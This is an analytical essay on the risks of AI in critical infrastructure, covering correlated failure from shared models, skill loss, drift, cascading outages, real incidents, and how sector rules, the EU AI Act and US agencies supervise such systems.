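Public indifference to infrastructure AI matters only if the systems can do serious harm and closer scrutiny could prevent some of it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that both are true. It says that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, transport and communications in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A model failure at a bank may give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may leave homes without power or water.

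Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, at higher stakes, and they want safeguards now because later changes will be much more expensive. A water plant, for example, might install a model this year to set chemical doses while it still has technicians who can work out the doses with a jar test. Ten years later, it may have cut those jobs, stopped using the old procedure and built its budget around the savings. Its managers would then have to hire and train people before they could safely switch the model off.

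Robert M. Lee makes a similar complaint in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). He writes that operators of factories, power grids and other industrial sites are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where it acts on physical equipment. Boards and investors are pressing for speed, so companies shorten their testing and examine new suppliers less carefully.

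Lee runs Dragos, which sells cybersecurity for industrial plants, and one of the proposed remedies is the kind of monitoring that Dragos provides. Lee reports that companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry, but those companies may also be better run in other ways. Most of Lee's examples concern hackers rather than AI that makes mistakes. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, likewise calls for resilient infrastructure mainly because attackers now use AI. The argument that AI itself could fail dangerously inside infrastructure therefore needs other support.

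### A thousand utilities and one model

Suppose 1,000 utilities each run their own control system. Each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independent of the others. (The figures in this example are invented.) On average, about 10 systems fail each year, and the total is rarely much higher or lower.

If all 1,000 utilities instead buy the same model from one supplier, and that model has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still 10 failures a year, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. But about 99 years out of 100 will have no failures, and in the remaining year every utility will fail. This is *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, supplier or assumption.

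| | Separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that 30 or more fail | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. The correlation between any two utilities' failures, written ρ, is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always fail together. If n utilities each fail with probability p, then:

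variance of the total = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the total usually is from its average. It is about 3 for the separate systems and about 100 for the shared model. If ρ is only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two utilities, the standard deviation is about 10, more than three times its value for separate systems.

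The shared model would also look safer for a long time. It would have a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, while the separate systems would produce about 100 failures for engineers to learn from.

Sharing a model may still be worthwhile, because a supplier with 1,000 customers can afford more testing than a small utility can. If that testing cut the model's yearly chance of failure to 0.1%, the average number of utility failures a year would fall from 10 to 1. Sharing would then be better unless a simultaneous failure did more than ten times as much harm per utility as an isolated one. It might, because a town whose waterworks fails can borrow tankers, chemicals and engineers from its neighbours, but not if their waterworks have failed too.

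Utilities can also lose a shared system even when the model works correctly. Lee expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what a plant would do if its supplier's software or data became unavailable overnight. If a supplier went bankrupt, all its customers would face that problem at about the same time.

It is unclear how far the example applies to K-water's plants, which share a developer and a basic design. If K-water fits each plant's models to that plant's own records, a bad fit at one plant may not recur at another, but a bug in the shared software could affect all of them.

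### Losing the ability to run things by hand

The example assumes that a utility fails whenever its model does, but staff can often take over. A fault in the shared model would interrupt service at 50 of the 1,000 utilities if 95% could switch to manual control, and at 500 if only half could. People who worry about skill loss fear that the share able to switch will fall from 95% towards half without anyone choosing it.

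The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners in five other countries warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during a failure. The loss would be gradual. Operators get less practice when a model works well, and people who join later may never set a dose themselves. Managers stop paying for training in a procedure that nobody uses. The model is most likely to fail in conditions missing from its training data, such as an extreme storm, when choosing a dose by hand is also hardest.

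An article on food logistics in SciTechDaily, adapted from one in The Conversation, describes the same process in warehouses and lorry depots. A company can't release, insure or sell a shipment until digital systems have approved it. Firms abandon manual procedures as too costly and stop training staff for overrides they never expect to need. In the article's stress test, the approval system freezes and drivers wait beside loaded lorries. Within days the digital records no longer match what is on the shelves. After about 72 hours people have to step in, often without paper procedures or the training to use them.

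The scenario is plausible, but AI plays little part in it. If a release code never arrives, the fault is in a database or a network, whatever software forecast the demand for the food. The article presents the scenario as a test, not a prediction, and the agencies write only that skills "may" fade. MakinaRocks also reported limited trust among operators, which suggests that some still rely on their own judgement.

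Skill loss is also easier to prevent than a hidden bug. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and what they can see and hear. Lee wants companies to keep the ability to operate without AI. Both measures take staff time, though, which companies often buy the software to save.

### Errors too small to set off an alarm

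A model can also lose accuracy over time while it appears to work normally. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift, and it happens when new data differ from the training data or when the plant has changed its process.

Here is how this might happen at a waterworks, again with invented numbers. Water leaves the settling basin at an average of 0.4 turbidity units, and an alarm sounds at 1. Over two years, the river's chemistry changes and the model's doses become slightly too low, so the average rises to 0.7 without setting off the alarm. Then a storm adds 0.5 units, which raises turbidity to 1.2. Before the drift, the same storm would have raised it to only 0.9. The operators blame the storm, although the drift had already used up half of the safety margin.

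Anna Corsaro, a security analyst, calls this "silent drift" in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The model keeps producing plausible outputs, and operators may not recognise that it is working outside the conditions it suits. Corsaro also describes how an advisory tool can gradually come to make the decisions as operators get used to accepting its recommendations. SK ecoplant announced such a change, but at another company it could happen unannounced. The two problems make each other worse, because an operator who has stopped questioning the doses is less likely to notice that they have drifted.

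A plant can catch much of this cheaply by plotting weekly averages instead of waiting for a single reading to cross a limit. Adding alarms does not always help, since false ones distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns, as the agencies also warn in their guidance. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because the models can invent false information.

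Corsaro claims that AI failures are harder to predict and diagnose than those of older equipment, not that they happen more often. The article gives no cases. One reason cases might be hard to find, according to Lee, is that many industrial sites collect too little equipment data to work out what went wrong after an incident, and AI adds another layer of decisions to reconstruct.

### From one sector to the next

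Infrastructure systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread. A power cut stops water pumps. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and many are cooled with water. If a data centre shuts down, a freight company may lose its routing software, which could delay a lorry carrying coagulant to a waterworks. Kolasky, one of the three Carnegie authors, had described many of these dependencies in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*. Kolasky formerly ran the National Risk Management Center at CISA and now works for Exiger, which sells AI-powered tools for managing supply-chain risk.

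In the Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues stress that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, which itself depends on power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to intervene while a failure is spreading.

AI could speed up the spread of a failure in two ways. First, when one system's output automatically triggers an action in another, nobody is there to question a strange number. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this tighter coupling and list it as a cause of cascading failure. Second, a cascade looks unlike anything in the training records. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with crises that exceed its training assumptions. A routing model's training data may include thousands of traffic jams, but perhaps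 no day when half the depots lost power. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want to limit what such systems may do on their own, with more human oversight where the consequences are worse.

Engineers can block some of these paths. For example, K-water's language model will run offline, so an outage at a distant data centre would not disable it.

### Real failures, with and without AI

The closest real match to the worked example is the faulty update that CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent out on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries that day.

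CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company added a detection feature that expected 21 inputs, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch because the tests, like the first updates, accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. By 29 July about 99% of the affected product's installations were running again.

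The product includes machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike states that the faulty file was separate from them. The company has a commercial reason to protect its AI's reputation, but a miscounted list can be explained without AI. This was a failure of ordinary automation. It is good evidence that one supplier can disable many organisations at once, but not of how often AI fails.

CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollouts, in which an update goes to a few customers first. In the worked example, the supplier might send a new model to 10 of the 1,000 utilities and stop if any had trouble. This works well for a fault that crashes a computer within minutes, but badly when utilities install a dosing model in spring and it sets the wrong dose for the algae in autumn.

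Ordinary software can hide a fault for that long too. On 12 November 2026, an outage of nearly 24 hours hit Microsoft 365 users in 74 countries and territories. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced it to a bug that had entered its network servers in July, and that the safeguards meant to contain the problem within a region failed. The next day, more than 10,000 companies had trouble with Workday, a business software service, because of an unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases.

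Criminals caused the best-known recent failures in food distribution. United Natural Foods (UNFI), a grocery wholesaler and the main distributor for the American chain Whole Foods, found intruders in its network in June 2025 and took some of its systems offline. It could not fill all its orders, and some shops ran short. SciTechDaily notes that a 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS stopped its plants although the animals, workers and buildings were all available, and that some Australian farmers managed to override the systems. Both attacks hit ordinary business software, so neither was a failure of AI, but they support the claim that food can be present and still not move.

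In October 2026 hackers attacked refrigeration systems at French supermarkets, with around 700 victims. Three weeks later, a second wave hit shops in Belgium, Sweden and several other countries and spoiled their stock (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). These attacks too were on ordinary automation. The French cybersecurity agency knew of attacks on remote controllers from several brands, so using a mix of suppliers did not prevent them. The weakness the French systems shared was that their controllers could be reached from the internet.

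The most visible failure of that autumn came on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. At a briefing that evening, reporters asked whether SMART, the agency's new AI system, had played a part. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, replied that SMART only gives controllers recommendations and has no connection to the main control systems, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Duffy blamed overloaded network equipment. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) quotes sources who blamed a network update that caused a crash. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that the head of the FAA told a House subcommittee on 1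 December that a contractor had accidentally set off the shutdown while trying to fix a network problem. These explanations differ in detail, but none of them includes AI as a cause.

Some commentators still see an indirect role for AI in that week's outages. Marcus (2026), in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*, calls AI partly responsible. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, suggest that AI could contribute by finding flaws in old software faster than people can fix them, leading to rushed repairs that break things. They cite a report that bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers such repairs had contributed to some of the outages. This may be true of some outages, but it does not fit the explanations that Microsoft and the FAA gave. Even where it is true, the AI was searching for flaws, not running the infrastructure, so better supervision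 of dosing models would not have helped.

An AI system was more directly involved in a freight accident in April 2022. A self-driving lorry that the company TuSimple was testing in Arizona, with two people on board, swerved across a motorway and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. According to an internal report described by the *Wall Street Journal*, the driving system had carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, because the people on board had switched on the system without restarting it properly. The fault may still have been in how the software stored commands rather than in anything the AI had learned.

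### How much the analogies prove

The Carnegie paper warns mainly about a model at a waterworks, food factory or power company making a bad decision that harms the public. None of these events was a failure of that kind, so much of the case rests on analogy. CrowdStrike is evidence about shared suppliers, UNFI about dependence on digital records, and the 1990s about connecting utilities to the internet. Each analogy assumes that AI will resemble older software in the relevant way. That assumption is fairly safe for shared suppliers, because companies distribute AI models in much the same way as other programs. It is weaker for drift and skill loss, because those dangers are supposed to come from what is new about AI.

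The other main reply is that people have often coped when automation failed. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Controllers had procedures for unreliable data, never completely lost radar or radio contact, and made exceptions for medical flights and critical cargo. Ryan also reports that the failure was in old equipment while recently installed digital equipment kept working, so delaying new technology can be risky too.

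But the controllers kept people safe largely by stopping the service. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, by Kerravala's count. A grounded aircraft is safe, but a city can't go without water for long, so a waterworks needs a fallback that keeps the plant running. The people who stepped in during 2026 had also learned their jobs before AI took over much of the work, so their success doesn't guarantee the same result in 2036.

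A waterworks could test its fallback without waiting for an accident. Once or twice a year, on a day when the river is cloudy, it could switch the dosing model off for a shift, have the staff set the dose with a supervisor watching, and compare the turbidity with the model's usual results. If the staff did as well as the model year after year, skill loss would not be a serious worry at that plant. If their results got worse, the managers would find out while the model could still take over.

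## The view that infrastructure AI is already supervised under other rules

Outsiders do check the results of a waterworks' AI, under laws that never mention AI, although warnings about drift and lost skills can suggest otherwise. A *sector regulator*, which oversees one industry whatever technology it uses, tests the drinking water, the meat or the lorry. If the product is unsafe, the company has broken the law and can't use its software as an excuse. On this view, infrastructure AI seems much more neglected than it is, because inspectors check waterworks that journalists and AI researchers seldom look at.

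### Judging the water rather than the software

American turbidity rules, for example, require a conventional treatment plant that draws on a river or lake to keep its filtered water at or below 0.3 turbidity units in at least 95% of each month's readings, and never above 1. The plant normally measures turbidity every four hours in its combined output and every 15 minutes at each filter. State inspectors usually visit every three years to examine the treatment equipment, pumps, controls, records and operators' qualifications. These rules are binding and apply equally whether a technician, a regression model or a language model chose the coagulant dose.

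Suppose an American plant used a model like Hwaseong's, and the model underdosed during a storm. Particles would get through the filters, turbidity readings would rise, and the plant would have to correct the dose or exceed the limit. Nobody would need to understand the model to see the problem. Rules about results also remain useful when the technology changes. If regulators had written detailed requirements for regression models ten years ago, they would now need new ones for language models, but the turbidity limit works for both.

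Physical equipment restricts the software too. An *interlock* is a device that blocks an action under set conditions, whatever command the control system sends. For example, a float switch can cut the power to a pump when a tank is full. A dosing pump has a maximum speed, and many plants feed it from a small tank that holds about a day's supply, so no command can empty the main chemical store into the water. These limits help most against extreme errors, especially overdoses. They do not prevent a coagulant dose that is slightly too low, which the plant can detect only with its meters.

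Freight has similar rules. If a routing program gives a driver more work than the legal driving hours allow, the recording device in the cab shows the breach. A roadside inspector can detect it without knowing what planned the route, and the haulier is responsible for it.

A regulator that judges results can miss a slow drift in dosing because the filters can mask it. Filtered water might stay below 0.3 units for months while the dosing drifts, and the official record would show no problem.

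### Slow adoption in dangerous work

Another reason for calm is that AI may reach dangerous work slowly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from developing products that use it and from adopting those products. Even after a laboratory publishes a method, a factory may need years to reorganise its work around it.

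Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence on safety from a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these uses rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Few use random forests, and none use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because testers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting. They also point out that the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes.

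One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already spotted the disease. The case shows why hospitals should be cautious, but it also weakens the argument, because the tool reached patients anyway. Slow adoption limits *exposure*, meaning how much a system is used and so how many chances it has to cause harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems in use are sound.

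The list of 50 also concerns decisions about people, so water treatment may follow a different pattern. K-water already uses random forests and, by its own count, has its system in more than 40 plants. Waterworks may be able to move faster because engineers can see within hours whether a dose cleared the water, while a court may wait years to learn whether a prediction about reoffending was right.

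American evidence fits the essay better. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, cites a finding that infrastructure sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and that more complex uses were still to come. But that evidence dates from early 2024.

### A camera at a poultry plant

Food law shows how a rule can govern an AI system without mentioning AI. Food scientists developed *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP) for astronauts' meals. It is now mandatory for most food businesses in the EU, apart from farms, and for American producers of meat, poultry, seafood and juice. A company lists the hazards that could make its food unsafe, finds the steps where it can control them, and sets a *critical limit* for each step. It then monitors each step, corrects any breach, checks that the monitoring works, and keeps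 records for inspectors.

In an American poultry plant, gut contents that may carry salmonella can spill onto a carcass when a machine removes the organs. The birds then go into a chiller, often a cold-water bath where one dirty bird can contaminate others. Many plants therefore have a control point just before the chiller, where the critical limit is no visible faeces on any carcass. A worker takes a few birds off the line at regular intervals and examines them. If one is dirty, the plant must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a recurrence, and keep unsafe birds off the market. It usually holds and rechecks the birds that have passed since the last clean sample.

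Now suppose a camera with image-recognition software replaces the worker. To use invented numbers, say the plant processes 10,000 birds an hour, 1% of them dirty, and the worker checked ten an hour. The worker had only about a 10% chance of finding a dirty bird in any given hour. A camera that checks every bird and recognises 90% of the dirty ones would flag about 90 of the 100 dirty birds each hour. On these figures the AI is a far better inspector. The law already covers the change, because the critical limit stays the same and the plant has to reassess its HACCP plan whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis.

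HACCP would catch several faults in the camera. If the camera stops working, the monitoring record has a gap and the plant has to hold the birds until someone checks them. If the number of flagged birds suddenly triples, the plant must look for the cause, whether that is a badly adjusted machine or a faulty model. If the camera misses a large share of dirty birds, a supervisor who checks some by hand will soon notice.

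A small blind spot is harder to find. Suppose a new feed changes the colour of the droppings, and the camera now passes one dirty bird in every 1,000. Over a 16-hour day, about 160 dirty birds enter the chiller while the record shows nothing wrong. A supervisor who still examines ten birds an hour has about a 15% chance each day of finding a dirty one, so the fault would take about a week to find on average. If the plant cuts these checks to ten birds per eight-hour shift, the daily chance falls to 2% and the average time to find the fault rises to 50 days. The company largely decides in its own plan how often to make these checks, and they look most wasteful when the camera seems to be working well.

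HACCP may miss other faults. A carcass can look clean and still carry salmonella, which neither a worker nor a camera can see, so plants also need laboratory tests. Government inspectors on American lines provide another visual check, but they can't see bacteria either. HACCP also controls only the hazards and failures that a company thought to include. If nobody considered how new lighting would affect the camera, the plan has no check for it.

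AI is much better supervised under existing rules in a dairy than at the poultry plant. A dairy can let AI adjust the heating in a pasteuriser to save energy, while a separate thermometer measures the milk. If the temperature falls below the critical limit, typically 72°C for 15 seconds, a valve sends the milk back to be heated again. The AI runs the process, and a simpler device measures the result. At the poultry plant, the AI is itself the measuring instrument, so its errors also corrupt the evidence that inspectors rely on. Hwaseong's dosing model is more like the dairy's AI, as long as somebody maintains the turbidity meters.

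### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding law with specific rules for AI in infrastructure. It places its heaviest ordinary duties, which include safety, documentation and oversight requirements, on *high-risk systems*. These are AI systems with uses listed in the Act, mostly in Annex III. The annex's infrastructure entry covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). The Act includes these systems because their failure could endanger life and health "at large scale", according to its *Recital 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

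The entry does not include food. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so regulators cannot add food by interpretation. A carcass camera therefore remains mainly a matter for food law, even though the EU treats large-scale food production and distribution as critical in its directive on the resilience of critical entities.

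Freight is also mostly outside the entry. "Road traffic" refers to running the road network. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classes software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a tool that only analyses traffic flow. A program that plans one company's deliveries seems even less likely to be covered. AI that is part of a lorry, train or aircraft can still be high-risk under separate product rules.

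The entry covers water, but only some of the AI used in water systems will count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists three conditions that a system must meet together. It must be a safety component, serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that a government has designated as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small town's, if only the city's operator has been designated.

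The meaning of "safety component" is also hard to determine. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience and does not affect safety does not qualify.

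A European copy of Hwaseong's dosing model would be hard to classify. The developer could describe it as a way to save chemicals, but a badly wrong dose could make people ill, which suggests that it is a safety component. But Recital 55 describes safety components as protective systems that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. The European Commission applies this idea to AI that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, comparing that AI to an emergency button. A plant of this type can't work without a coagulant dose, so the model that sets the dose could fall outside the high-risk rules even though they cover an AI pressure sensor in the same network.

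Some of the Commission's electricity examples are just as puzzling. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns is high-risk, while AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could disturb the electricity supply, but leaves such forecasts out of the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect. All of these examples come from non-binding draft guidance that the Commission published before the EU adopted the new definition.

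The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
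- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer has two days to report a disruption to infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report most other cases. The infrastructure category is narrow because the disruption must be "irreversible". If a waterworks lost supply for a day and then recovered fully, that might not qualify unless it also caused one of the other reportable outcomes. An underdose that staff corrected in time would not qualify, although engineers could learn a lot from it.

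### A later start for the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to start for infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months.

| Rule in the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
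| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the general-purpose models behind chatbots and fine their developers, while a European waterworks does not yet have high-risk duties under the Act. This is weaker evidence than it seems that lawmakers put visible AI first, because the delay applies to every use in Annex III, including prominent ones such as facial recognition and hiring software. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Lawmakers had also put infrastructure on the high-risk list from the start.

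The delay gives companies more time to install systems that may never have to meet the new requirements, because of an exemption for older systems. If a private water company installs a high-risk dosing model before December 2027, the requirements will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Even a new copy can qualify for the exemption if the developer had already sold the same type and model before that date. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

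The Omnibus also moved machinery, which can include food-processing machines, out of the Act's main product rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Sector rules could eventually offer the same protection, and people who know the machines would apply them. But Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the AI Act's strict requirements as one of the limits on risky AI, and those requirements do not yet constrain AI in infrastructure.

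### American assessments, guidance and incident reports

The United States has relied more on federal agencies and voluntary advice. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess that sector's AI risks within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The order bound the agencies but did not require a waterworks or food company to do anything.

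The GAO compared the assessments with six activities that it considered essential to any AI risk assessment. None of the 17 completed all six.

| Activity | Assessments that fully did it |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 of 17 |

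The assessments' main omission was the probability of harm. Only one estimated it, and none combined it with severity to measure the level of risk. An agency could therefore write that AI might disrupt a water supply, and recommend backup systems, without knowing whether this risk mattered more than the others on its list. The agencies blamed the short deadline, the rapid change in AI and a lack of data. The template they received from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also left out several of the missing items.

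DHS issued a better template in August 2024. In it, the department asked for specific threats and consequences, linked safeguards to particular uses, and allowed percentages or rankings, but still did not fully cover likelihood. The department promised to fill the remaining gaps by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the assessments. The GAO had kept its findings for each sector confidential because the information could be sensitive, so the public cannot tell how good the water or food assessment was.

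In December 2025, CISA, which is part of DHS, and its foreign partners published more practical guidance, the source of the warnings about drift and lost manual skills. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits their operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The guidance is voluntary, but a regulator or insurer could still use it as a standard of good practice.

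A binding duty to report cyber incidents is close but not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require covered organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Those duties begin only after CISA issues a final rule. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reports that CISA moved the rule's deadline from October 2025 to May 2026 and that industry had objected to an earlier version. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*,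 2026).

Even a final rule under CIRCIA would do little to reveal AI failures. The law concerns events that threaten computer systems or data without lawful authority, such as intrusions, so it should help with attacks on infrastructure, including AI-assisted ones. But a waterworks has lawful authority to run a dosing model it installed itself, so a bad dose caused by the model's error would not normally be covered.

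### Small utilities and regulators without AI expertise

Supervision by results depends on people who can take the measurements and act on them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve no more than 3,300 people. Some have a single operator, who may look after several towns. Such a utility might buy a dosing model because it can't hire another technician, and it would then have nobody to notice drift or take over during a storm. States can also let systems serving 500 people or fewer take one turbidity reading a day instead of one every four hours, so a bad dose could go unrecorded for most of a day.

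The European rules are likely to have a similar gap. Under the draft guidelines, the high-risk duties don't apply to a utility unless a government has designated it as a critical entity, and small utilities are the least likely to be designated. According to McCann FitzGerald, a designated utility doesn't have to tell its AI supplier that it has been designated, though it can demand compliance in the purchase contract. That works for a utility with lawyers and engineers who know what to ask for. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Employers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could, but now they only have to support its development.

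Regulators also lack expertise and data. An inspector who doesn't know machine learning can read a turbidity record, but may not be able to tell whether a model's training data included a severe algal bloom or whether a software update changed the doses. The agencies that wrote the American assessments lacked data on how their sectors used AI, and several EU countries were late to set up the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. Hiring specialists would help, but water regulators have to compete with technology companies for them.

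Regulators can also meet resistance when they try to check more than the water itself. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water-industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. Adding AI checks to the same inspections could face similar objections, although this dispute was about cybersecurity and the agency's legal powers.

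Expertise alone would not solve the problem of shared suppliers, because sector regulators inspect one plant at a time. If 1,000 utilities use the same model, each inspector may find clear water and good records, but perhaps none will have the authority to examine the company whose next update will reach all 1,000. The AI Act has an important advantage over ordinary water law because it puts duties on suppliers. But for infrastructure, those duties start in December 2027 and will cover only systems classified as high-risk.

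## The view that frontier models deserve to come first

People who would put frontier models first argue that these models could do far greater damage than AI in infrastructure, that a few developers can fix a fault for millions of users at once, and that no established inspector will catch what the developers miss. They can hold this view and still accept that AI in infrastructure can cause harm.

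Few people who hold this view explicitly compare frontier models with mundane infrastructure uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments that attended a summit at Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and 29 countries nominated advisers. The review shows how seriously governments and researchers take these models, but it is about general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence that anyone compared the models with dosing software and ranked the software lower.

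Developers' safety frameworks, company policies for handling dangerous models, reflect similar priorities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says that these frameworks generally require tests for certain abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the areas developers agree on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

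### Larger worst cases

If each customer used 300 litres a day, the Hwaseong plant could supply about 870,000 people. A bad dose there could be very serious. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite got through a water-treatment plant, made about 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50. But Chin defines a catastrophic risk as something like "several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global order. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

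The gap comes mainly from how harm spreads. The Congressional Research Service explains in *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) that American water systems generally do not connect to one another, so an attack on one would disrupt a community rather than several states. If a frontier model helped someone make and release an infectious agent, the disease could cross borders. It would also be harder to undo than water contamination because nobody can recall a pathogen, whereas a utility can flush its mains and correct the dose.

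This argument is weaker for electricity, because local grids connect to a larger transmission network and an attack on that network could affect several states. It is also weaker where many utilities depend on one supplier. In the earlier example, 1,000 utilities with separate pipes failed at the same time because they shared a model. So the worst case for infrastructure AI may be much larger than the failure of one plant, though it is probably still smaller than a pandemic.

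### Fixing a fault at its source

Suppose 5,000 companies build products on one language model, and users discover that it gives dangerous advice about mixing chemicals. If the products access the model over the internet, its developer can retrain it or add a filter, and all the products improve, perhaps within days. Without the developer's help, regulators would have to find and correct each product individually. The EU AI Act reflects this reasoning by defining *systemic risk* partly by whether the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and their customers.

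This advantage is smaller for a dosing model that its supplier fits to each plant separately, because correcting one plant's model would not correct the others.

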